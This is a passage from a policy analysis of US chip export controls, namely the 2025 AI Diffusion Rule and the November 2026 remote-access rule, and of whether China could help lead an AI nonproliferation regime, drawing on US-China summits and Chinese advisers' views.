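Peaceful use of AI chips would also be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium, but the same H200 chip can run hospital software or weapons simulations, and there is no agreed inspection system through which a foreign supplier could determine which of these a Chinese data centre was running. The US government can therefore say that it cannot recognise a right to peaceful use until somebody can verify the use.

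Even so, the claim matters more for a future regime than the other two, because civilian access is the obvious reward for states that abstain, which would include the countries that voted for China's resolution. If Beijing dropped the claim to join Washington in a suppliers' club, it would lose some of the influence over those countries that makes it useful as a co-guarantor.

### What sort of regime Beijing could accept

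The doctrine allows for rules on dangerous uses and users but is much less open to rules that rank states. In September 2026 Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance and that dialogue with Washington should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A regime consistent with these statements would set the same rules for both powers, leave room for developing countries, and promise civilian access to those who complied.

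Nothing in China's Global AI Governance Initiative contradicts the goal of keeping AI from terrorists and criminals. Bessent proposed this in May 2026, when he described a protocol to stop "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "nonproliferation" to mean the same thing, but Beijing would object to their proposal to tighten the chip controls at the same time.

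Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in which the United States and its allies withhold chips from countries that refuse safeguards, is almost exactly the selective supplier group that the white paper attacks. China might still join such a group if it helped write the rules. It already belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it applies the doctrine less rigidly than the white paper states it.

MIRI's draft treaty would give China the equality it asks for, through a veto and a presumption that it could buy chips for monitored sites. But the treaty would also deny chips to countries outside the agreement and let two powers decide for everyone else. China would have trouble defending those terms to the governments it has promised to protect from exclusive clubs.

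Beijing could also reject a safety test if American officials present it as an American standard, even if it might accept the same test as a joint one. According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and roll them out to the world.

### Differences among Chinese advisers

Chinese scholars and policy advisers agree that the chip controls are harmful, but disagree about how much the controls should affect talks on AI safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Fudan University's analysis, by contrast, chips are the most consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity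 in the AI dialogue. Sun's approach would allow a safety agreement to go ahead while the controls stay in place, whereas every new restriction would count against the talks under Fudan's.

The advisers also disagree about who should lead. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several views from May 2026. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-regarded foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring the world to an effective framework. This is about as close as any prominent Chinese institution comes to endorsing co-leadership. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants developing countries included from the start, rejects a closed club of technological powers, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or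 compliance frameworks that Washington defines alone. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, considers any sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow exchanges, such as on safety testing and how to communicate after an AI incident.

Chinese officials seldom concede publicly that narrower controls could be legitimate, but Chen and Chen accept that the United States may protect some areas, such as military AI and classified data. They oppose broad controls partly because they think these backfire, pushing China to develop its own chips and cutting American researchers off from Chinese partners.

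Chinese commentators disagree about whether the controls follow a plan. In 2022 China Daily called them well calculated. In November 2026 Chen Hong of East China Normal University still spoke of "technological containment", but he told Global Times that the remote access rule was hasty and reflected domestic pressure and fights between US departments (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). If he is right, American policy is easier to change than the official account implies, but also harder to predict. None of these advisers speaks for the government or could publish a direct attack on its position, so the real range of opinion may be wider.

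### Belief or bargaining position

Public statements are poor evidence of what leaders believe. Their timing, and what the government does alongside them, is somewhat better evidence.

In November 2026 Beijing adjusted its talk of containment to the diplomatic calendar, as it should if that talk were only a bargaining position. On 13 November, six days before a summit, a reporter asked whether the expected restrictions would violate the trade agreement with Washington. Mao did not say that they would, and called on both sides to carry out their leaders' understandings, according to Global Times' *China opposes abuse of export controls amid reported new US chip restrictions*. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, after BIS had acted. Two days later Xi received Trump in Shenzhen and called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always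 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cited Xinhua. When reporters asked about chips again on 23 November, Guo said only that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

Beijing had reason to hold back, since strong retaliation would have threatened the wider trade truce. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue of the current round within their trade talks, which makes it easier to trade one issue against another.

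Other Chinese behaviour is hard to explain as bargaining. Six days after Xi and Trump agreed a truce in October 2025, China told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In December it required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) describes both measures. Because domestic chips and tools are generally worse, the measures make sense mainly if Beijing expects American restrictions to last or return.

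If Beijing had complained about the controls only to get better terms, it would probably have welcomed the chance to buy Nvidia's H200. Yet Bessent reported few Chinese orders in November 2026, and Beijing had discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. This evidence is not conclusive, because Beijing may have objected to the American terms, which included a share of the revenue and testing in the United States. Beijing had claimed in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 might contain a backdoor, so the testing was bound to arouse suspicion. According to Fudan University's analysis, China is unlikely to accept such "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

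Chinese leaders most likely do believe that Washington wants to keep China behind, but they negotiate anyway. The Shenzhen agreement on human control of military AI came three days after the remote access rule, so this belief does not prevent them from signing limited agreements. It probably makes larger ones harder to reach, because leaders who expect the controls to return will give little in exchange for a licence that Washington can revoke.

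## The AI Diffusion Rule and the rule that replaced it

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted every country into three groups and determined how much AI computing power each could buy. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, thought it might be the most ambitious technological statecraft in modern history.

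BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a narrower rule in November 2026. Both rules put China among the denied countries. But the Diffusion Rule is probably the closest any government has come to writing an AI nonproliferation regime into law, so it gives some idea of what would have to change before China could help run one.

### The three groups of countries

Earlier chip controls applied to particular destinations and customers. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions for countries and buyers that BIS trusted.

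The favoured group had 18 members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Some summaries count 19 because BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) also lists the United States. BIS said these governments had taken measures against diversion, the rerouting of chips to forbidden users. It also expected companies there to use AI in ways that advanced the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. A company headquartered in one of the 18 could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying that it would not pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model.

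The denied group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged.

All other countries formed a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts their number at about 120, though subtracting the other two groups from the membership of the United Nations leaves about 150. Buyers in these countries had three ways to get chips:

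- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters.
- **Licensed orders.** Larger purchases needed a licence and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could get a higher allocation, but the list of such governments was blank when BIS published it.
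- **Approved operators.** A company could apply for approval of its data centres and then import far more. BIS offered a national approval, which came with its own quotas for each country, and a universal one, which let an operator build in many countries within geographic limits.

Applicants for approval needed a record of providing physical, digital and staff security at their sites, or a credible plan to do so. They also needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. BIS would also examine their business with governments and armed forces in the denied group.

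### The quotas in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the national allocation comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

By the same division, the small-order limit is about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. BIS set the quotas in TPP rather than chips, so a country that bought newer, more powerful chips would get fewer of them. National Law Review puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP, so the national allocation would cover around 22,000 B200s.

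An allocation of 50,000 H100s over three years is small compared with the largest American clusters. xAI's Colossus alone held four times as many chips of this class in June 2025. But if the whole allocation were in a single cluster and each H100 ran at half its peak 8-bit speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks. BIS controlled models trained with more operations than that.

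BIS wrote that the middle group of countries would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". By this arithmetic, the quota did not guarantee that they would stay below the frontier. That depended on the chips arriving over several years and going to many buyers, and on the frontier advancing in the meantime. The small-order limit was safer, since 1,700 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

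### The control on model weights

BIS also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. This was the first US export control on model weights. The threshold was a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Unlike that ceiling, it did not limit training, and an American company needed permission only to send the weights abroad.

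The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models and ordinary use of closed models through an app or a programming interface. BIS was trying to control where the weights and the largest clusters were located, and wanted the rest of the world to keep using American AI.

The control on weights also affected remote access. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), BIS would presume that certain cloud services resulted in an unauthorised export of a controlled model, which in effect barred cloud companies from renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese developers.

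### Comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

BIS used the vocabulary of nonproliferation, describing its strategy as one for "controlling the proliferation of advanced AI models". Like the nuclear treaty, the AI Diffusion Rule ranks countries and gives those in the middle access to the technology in return for accepting conditions. The security requirements for approved data centres serve some of the same purposes as safeguards at a nuclear site.

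| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The states that negotiated it | The United States | The United States |
| What puts a state in the top rank | A nuclear test before 1967 | American trust in its export controls and its alignment | Absence from the lists of risky destinations |
| Limits on those who already have the technology | No transfers of weapons, and a promise to negotiate disarmament | None on American training | None on American training |
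| Who checks | An international agency | BIS, relying partly on companies' certifications | BIS, relying on sellers to check their customers' customers |
| What the other states get | Help with civilian nuclear energy | Chips up to a quota, and more for secure sites | Chips without a quota, under licence for some |
| Where China stands | Recognised nuclear-weapon state | Denied | Denied, including large-scale remote access |

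The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but the states without nuclear weapons chose to join it and received promises in exchange. Most middle-group countries could buy American AI chips freely until January 2025. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, took that access away and offered some of it back on conditions.

The two rankings also used different criteria for the top rank. The treaty recognises nuclear-weapon states by a historical fact, so it includes two that Washington regarded as adversaries. BIS ranked countries by how far it trusted them. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Britain and France were in the favoured group, while Russia and China were in the denied group. Germany and Japan, which have renounced nuclear weapons, were also favoured. A ranking based on trust can reflect an alliance, but it excludes a rival that already has the technology, and a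 nonproliferation regime needs that rival's cooperation most.

### The case for the Diffusion Rule and the objections

BIS argued for licensing chips worldwide because Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A rule that named only China could not stop this, and a worldwide licence would at least show officials where the chips went. Stolen model weights are a worse problem, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once. The promise of extra chips gave data-centre operators a reason to invest in security, and a site well protected against Chinese spies is also better protected against terrorists.

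A defender of the Diffusion Rule could add that comparing it with a treaty is unfair. BIS was writing an export regulation under an American law that treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, and it never claimed to be negotiating a bargain between equals. That seems right, and it rebuts the charge of hypocrisy. But it also means that the rule, as BIS wrote it, cannot serve as a model for shared leadership.

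Allies objected to the line between the first group and the second. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, although the EU is a single market. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the second, including Poland, Portugal and Iceland, and so was Israel. Some of these countries may well have had weaker export controls than those in the first group, but Portugal hardly seems a serious smuggling risk.

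Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that several prominent American technology firms publicly criticised the Diffusion Rule for holding back American business without dealing with the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. Nikakhtar (2025), in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, reports the critics' argument that the rule could weaken American competitiveness and innovation. Whether they were right depends largely on whether customers had another supplier. In 2025 they mostly did not, and Huawei still cannot meet demand even inside China. A cap might still have persuaded governments to prepare for a Chinese supplier, and the cost to American companies would have appeared only years later.

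Status was also an issue for the middle group, because a foreign regulator had given these countries a quota and ranked them below their neighbours. BIS never applied the quotas, so there is no evidence on how many governments would have complied, sought a better deal or turned to other suppliers.

### The decision not to enforce it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two or three days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS cited the burden on industry and the diplomatic tension with partners given "second-tier" status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a strategy that would be "inclusive" of trusted countries while still keeping the technology from adversaries.

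The older controls on China stayed in force, and BIS added guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating US export rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them in breach of those rules. A country that accepted Ascend chips as a reward for abstaining from dangerous AI could therefore expose its companies to US penalties. This makes it harder for China to supply benefits as a co-guarantor, however many chips Huawei can make.

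Dropping the Diffusion Rule also removed its restriction on remote access, and the replacement rule took eighteen months. In place of the restriction, BIS warned that renting computing power to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag requires a seller to investigate, but many companies evidently decided that ordinary rentals were lawful.

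### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule at all.

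The main provision depends on who uses the chips, wherever they are. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in another denied country, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's workload across linked sites. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. The seller must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator won't disclose this, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

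Chinese companies can still rent smaller clusters. Running at half their peak speed, 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in under seven weeks, but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting a frontier training run from a single operator, but still leaves them a good deal of useful computing. BIS will also judge licence applications case by case, whereas it normally presumes denial for direct sales to China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions one exception to that presumption, a case-by-case route for some weaker chips.

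National Law Review points out that nothing in the new rule stops a Chinese company from renting a chip installed in the United States, since that chip has not left the country.

The legal basis is also open to question. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the customer receives no goods. It then supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS now claims the authority anyway. It also asserts that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past arrangements contestable. A court may eventually have to decide, and until then neither the industry nor Beijing can be sure how much of the restriction will last.

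BIS named five countries that it considers at high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips sent to any of them now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipment. BIS will consider how good a country's export controls are and how well it works with American enforcement. BIS can add more countries, and has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

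### What survives of the tiers

The new rule formally abolished the three groups, the national quotas, the approval programme for data centres and the control on model weights. A looser ranking remains, with China and the other embargoed countries still at the bottom. Countries that need licences rank above them, and now include the five named for diversion risk as well as others that already needed licences before 2025. All other countries can buy fairly freely.

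The Diffusion Rule restricted chip exports to every country that BIS had not put on a trusted list, whereas BIS now restricts them only to countries it has put on a suspect list. Poland and Portugal therefore no longer have a quota.

Some of the Diffusion Rule's logic now applies to particular organisations instead of countries. Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for approved entities. According to CustomsMobile, Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence since July 2026. The rules also rank chip designers, so a factory can more easily make an advanced chip for a designer from certain trusted countries or Taiwan than for one from Israel.

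The new rule also has a narrower purpose. BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule partly to limit how many countries could train frontier models, and to gain time to study each generation of models before it spread. The new rule does not limit what Brazil or Malaysia may develop, as long as the computing power does not go to China or another denied country. It is a better-enforced embargo, and less like a nonproliferation regime than the Diffusion Rule was.

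### Whether China could help to run such a system

Beijing condemned both rules, and the second also cut off rented computing power, which either side might have used in negotiations. Still, much of the Diffusion Rule does not depend on denying China access. Its quotas, security conditions and threshold of 10²⁶ operations could work under joint management if several clauses changed.

China's place on the list is probably the easiest part to change. The denied group follows US arms embargoes, and the embargo on China dates from 1989, so removing China from the group would also raise the question of weapons sales. A separate list for AI would avoid this. Under the Emirati exception, BIS can approve named organisations in a country that otherwise needs licences, and it could in principle approve a monitored data centre in China the same way. Approval would then depend on how the site was secured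 and inspected, rather than where its owner was headquartered.

The duties of the leading states would need more work, because BIS controlled only what left the United States. China would accept the 10²⁶-operation threshold as a shared rule only if it also bound American developers, perhaps by requiring both countries to report training runs above the threshold and test the models before release.

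A nonproliferation regime co-led by China would have to end the exemption for open-weight models, at least for dangerous ones. The exemption made some sense in an American regulation because BIS cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing its weights, but the Chinese government can. The United States would also have to withdraw its warning about Huawei's chips, because otherwise China could hardly supply computing power to countries that abstained.

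Someone would also have to set the quotas and the lists. A joint council like the one in MIRI's treaty could do this, or each government could write the same thresholds into its own export law, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply common guidelines through national licences. Under the second approach, Washington and Beijing would keep control of their own officials and would not have to obey each other's regulators.

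The United States and China would find it harder to agree on which countries to deny. The current list includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, and China is unlikely to help enforce an American embargo against Russia. The two governments might agree to deny dangerous systems to any state that refused inspection, but the United States would then have to accept that Russia could qualify for those systems by admitting inspectors.

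The November 2026 rule would be a poor starting point for a nonproliferation regime co-led by China. If China were removed from its list, the rule would still stop Russian or Iranian companies from renting large amounts of computing power, but it has no quotas, no control on model weights and no security standard that a country could meet to earn more access.

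## The argument that the controls rule out Chinese co-leadership

Beijing has reached limited agreements on AI with Washington while the US chip controls were in force. Helping to run an AI nonproliferation regime would ask much more of it. One argument concludes that no state in China's position would take this on:

1. A lasting regime needs the second AI power, China, to help enforce it.
2. A state will not enforce a denial order that also denies it. (A denial order is a set of rules by which some states withhold a technology from others.)
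3. The US chip controls put China in that position.
4. So China will not co-lead the regime while the controls stand.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. It matters because of step 1. If the regime needs China as an enforcer, Washington has to choose between the chip controls and a regime that lasts.

### Whether the regime needs China as an enforcer

The United States and its allies might be able to run a nonproliferation regime without China. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, needs only the five participants that control the supply chain for advanced chips.

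However, these five control chips but not models, and only Beijing can stop Chinese labs from publishing dangerous weights. As Chinese chip production grows, the five will also control a smaller share of chips.

This is a good reply, but it only shows that the regime needs China to restrain Chinese companies, and a state that does only this is an ordinary member. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the argument would have to claim that a state will not even keep the rules of an order that denies it something. That is hard to believe, because more than 180 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them keep its rules.

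The argument therefore applies with full force only to designs like MIRI's draft treaty, which cannot operate without Chinese votes and Chinese inspectors.

### Whether a denied state will enforce denial on others

Germany and Japan look like counterexamples, because they help enforce a regime that bars them from having nuclear weapons. Both have renounced those weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members refuse nuclear exports to states that don't meet its conditions.

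But Germany and Japan consented to the treaty, and in return they got benefits including American protection and large civilian nuclear industries. The treaty also places the same restrictions on almost every country. China never agreed to the chip controls, gets nothing in return for them, and is one of only a few countries that face them in full. The premise should therefore be that a state will not enforce controls that others imposed on it to keep it behind. This version is more plausible, but it depends on whether Beijing thinks Washington means the controls to keep China behind.

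Even in this form the premise seems too strong, because governments mostly enforce rules out of fear of what the rules prevent, not as a favour to the state imposing export controls on them. The Soviet Union worked with Washington against the spread of nuclear weapons while Western states embargoed strategic goods to it through COCOM, their export control committee. Resentment probably makes a state do less and demand more in return, but it doesn't follow that the state will do nothing.

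### Whether the chip controls put China in that position

The chip controls and a nonproliferation regime would be separate sets of rules. China would enter the regime as a state that already has the technology, whereas the controls withhold only part of an input to it. States often cooperate on one matter while restricting each other on another. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. BIS had tightened the chip rules two days before the meeting began.

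But the export controls and the regime's rules would overlap wherever the regime worked by rationing chips. BIS would presumably administer the American side of both, with similar thresholds and licences. A Chinese official asked to help keep advanced chips out of a third country would be defending a system that also keeps them out of China, and would have to explain this to the third country.

The export controls overlap less with a regime that controls something other than chips, such as the release of dangerous model weights or the sale of hacking tools to criminals. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that China is unlikely to help police chip exports to other countries while the same rules deny chips to China. China might still help keep dangerous models from terrorists.

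### How the controls could make China less willing

"The controls" can affect Chinese cooperation in several ways, and lifting them would not undo all of these equally.

The most obvious reason is distrust. A government that thinks Washington wants to keep it behind will suspect any limit Washington proposes. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. On the same day China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using its rules on remote access and advanced semiconductors to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that the ministry also complained of Treasury sanctions on Chinese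 AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

Distrust does the most harm on issues where a regime most needs Chinese help. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise American officials against using safety talks to press China on open-weight models. They argue that Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese companies, especially as the US government encourages open models at home. This may be sensible advice for a first round of talks, but a nonproliferation regime that never covered dangerous open-weight models would have a very large gap.

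Having the same people handle both chip controls and AI talks probably adds to Beijing's distrust. Bessent, whose department helped write the November chip rule, also leads the AI dialogue for the United States, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though this means he could offer something on chips. Some distrust would remain even without the chip controls, because Beijing has many other grievances. In July 2024 it suspended talks with Washington on arms control and nonproliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan.

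The weaker party also has a reason to wait, since an early freeze would lock in the leader's advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates any talks on cooperation, according to the US government-funded broadcaster VOA. McGuire wants a deal with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" and some constraints on China's AI development. That is unlikely to reassure anyone in Beijing who suspects that the weaker party will give up more.

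The controls have opposing effects on China's incentive to delay limits. They widen the gap, so an early freeze would leave China at a greater disadvantage. But they also make catching up harder, and a government that had lost hope of catching up might want limits quickly, before it fell further behind. China's investment in its own chips suggests that it has not lost hope. A trailing state would want to catch up even without controls, so lifting them would not remove this reason for delay and might well strengthen it.

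Demands to lift the controls can also use up the time available for AI talks. Officials who have a day or two with their counterparts raise what matters most to them, and for China that has often been chips. This problem is easier to manage than distrust, because governments can discuss chips in separate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want this separation, but the US and Chinese governments have instead made their AI dialogue part of their trade talks.

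Chinese self-sufficiency is a different kind of problem because it changes what the two governments can do, regardless of what they want. As long as Chinese labs depend on chips from TSMC's factories, a regime can count and ration much of their computing power at a few plants outside China. A separate Chinese supply chain removes that shared point of control. Trump acknowledged the risk on 20 November, saying that "China makes chips too" and that without American sales "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

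Once that supply chain is large, only Beijing can control it, and the factories would remain even after Washington lifted the controls. The United States would need China as an enforcer more than it does now and would have less to offer in return. China would then have chips to withhold from other states, which would make it better able to serve as a co-guarantor, though perhaps less interested in doing so.

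### The rival argument from the American lead

Bessent, by contrast, argued in May 2026 that Beijing was willing to discuss AI safety because the United States was ahead. If the chip controls protect that lead, his argument implies that they make China more willing to talk. Easing them to win Chinese cooperation would then be a mistake, because China would have less reason to talk if it caught up.

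The events of April 2026 suggest one reason why being behind could make a state want to talk. Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. The group has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for restarting the talks. Chinese institutions had good reason to fear that the model could find holes in their software but could not use it to check, and talking to Washington was one of the few ways to learn more.

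This supports Bessent's point about the lead. It is weaker evidence for the chip controls, because nobody knows how much smaller the lead would be without them. A state that is behind may also join talks mainly to get the controls lifted, in which case the controls would have brought it to the talks but diverted them from nonproliferation.

A related argument is that a lead can make it easier for the United States to negotiate and to take more care with its own models. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Similarly, if American labs are six months ahead, they can test a model for two extra months and still release it four months before a Chinese equivalent. With no lead, the same delay would put a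 Chinese lab ahead.

That seems right, but three such delays would use up the six-month lead if China did not slow down too. An American government that took its own safety tests seriously would eventually want Chinese labs to run similar ones, and would again have to ask what Beijing wanted in return.

McGuire combines the two positions. He favours tighter controls to keep the largest possible lead, and maintains that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He claims only that talks on safety would remain possible, and he may be right. The controls could bring China into such talks and still make it refuse to enforce anything on others. Bessent's argument and the four-step argument conflict only on the policy question of whether Washington would get more from Beijing by tightening the controls or by easing them.

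### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip controls, but it achieved little. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, and that the Chinese officials wanted the export controls lifted.

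The 2024 Geneva talks are the best evidence that the controls can crowd out every other topic. They are also a problem for Bessent's argument, because American labs were ahead then too and their lead produced no useful discussion. But the controls were not the only cause of the mismatch between the two sides. Singer suggests that only one side took the extreme risks seriously at the time. Diplomats with no technical staff would also have struggled to discuss model testing even if chips had never come up.

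Later that year, US President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls were still in place, and BIS extended them in December. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government thought the policy was wise for itself, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

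### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Bessent's proposed protocol for keeping powerful models from non-state actors came out of this meeting, and on 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

This is closer to nonproliferation than anything discussed in Geneva. A defender of the four-step argument could reply that Washington had cleared the H200 for sale to China some months earlier, and that perhaps easing the chip controls made the rest possible. The timing fits, but China bought few of the chips, so they can hardly have been much of an inducement.

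In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a dialogue in which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026), a security journal, compares the two governments' accounts of the agreement. The American account mentions an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account adds that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control.

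After the summit, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what China hoped to get from the November exchange. Its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites someone involved on the Chinese side, lists shared definitions of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that would give China a full role and other countries a voice. The rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

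The list does not include chips. If it reflects what Chinese negotiators wanted, their position had changed considerably since Geneva, even though the controls remained in place. However, they may have expected to raise chips in the parallel trade talks.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi reached their agreement on human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its rule on remote access. Bessent announced it afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) On 20 November Trump added he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would take place.

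The Shenzhen summit is weaker evidence against the view that chip controls prevent cooperation than it first appears. Xi went ahead with it even though Washington tightened the controls the same week, but he had strong reasons to do so. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as a chance for Xi to show that Beijing could keep up relations with Washington while hosting a major regional gathering. The trade truce between the two countries also expires on 10 January 2027. A government can decide that a chip rule isn't worth ruining a summit over and still hold the rule against Washington when a larger agreement comes up.

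The promise itself required little sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, so a strict rule on human involvement might mean giving up some of that speed. But nobody has published a list of decisions that humans must make, so it is hard to say what either army has given up.

As of early December, there was no confirmation that officials had met for the separate November exchange, and no known result. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on a Chinese news site on 24 November, still described the exchange as due that month, though this may only repeat the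 September announcement.

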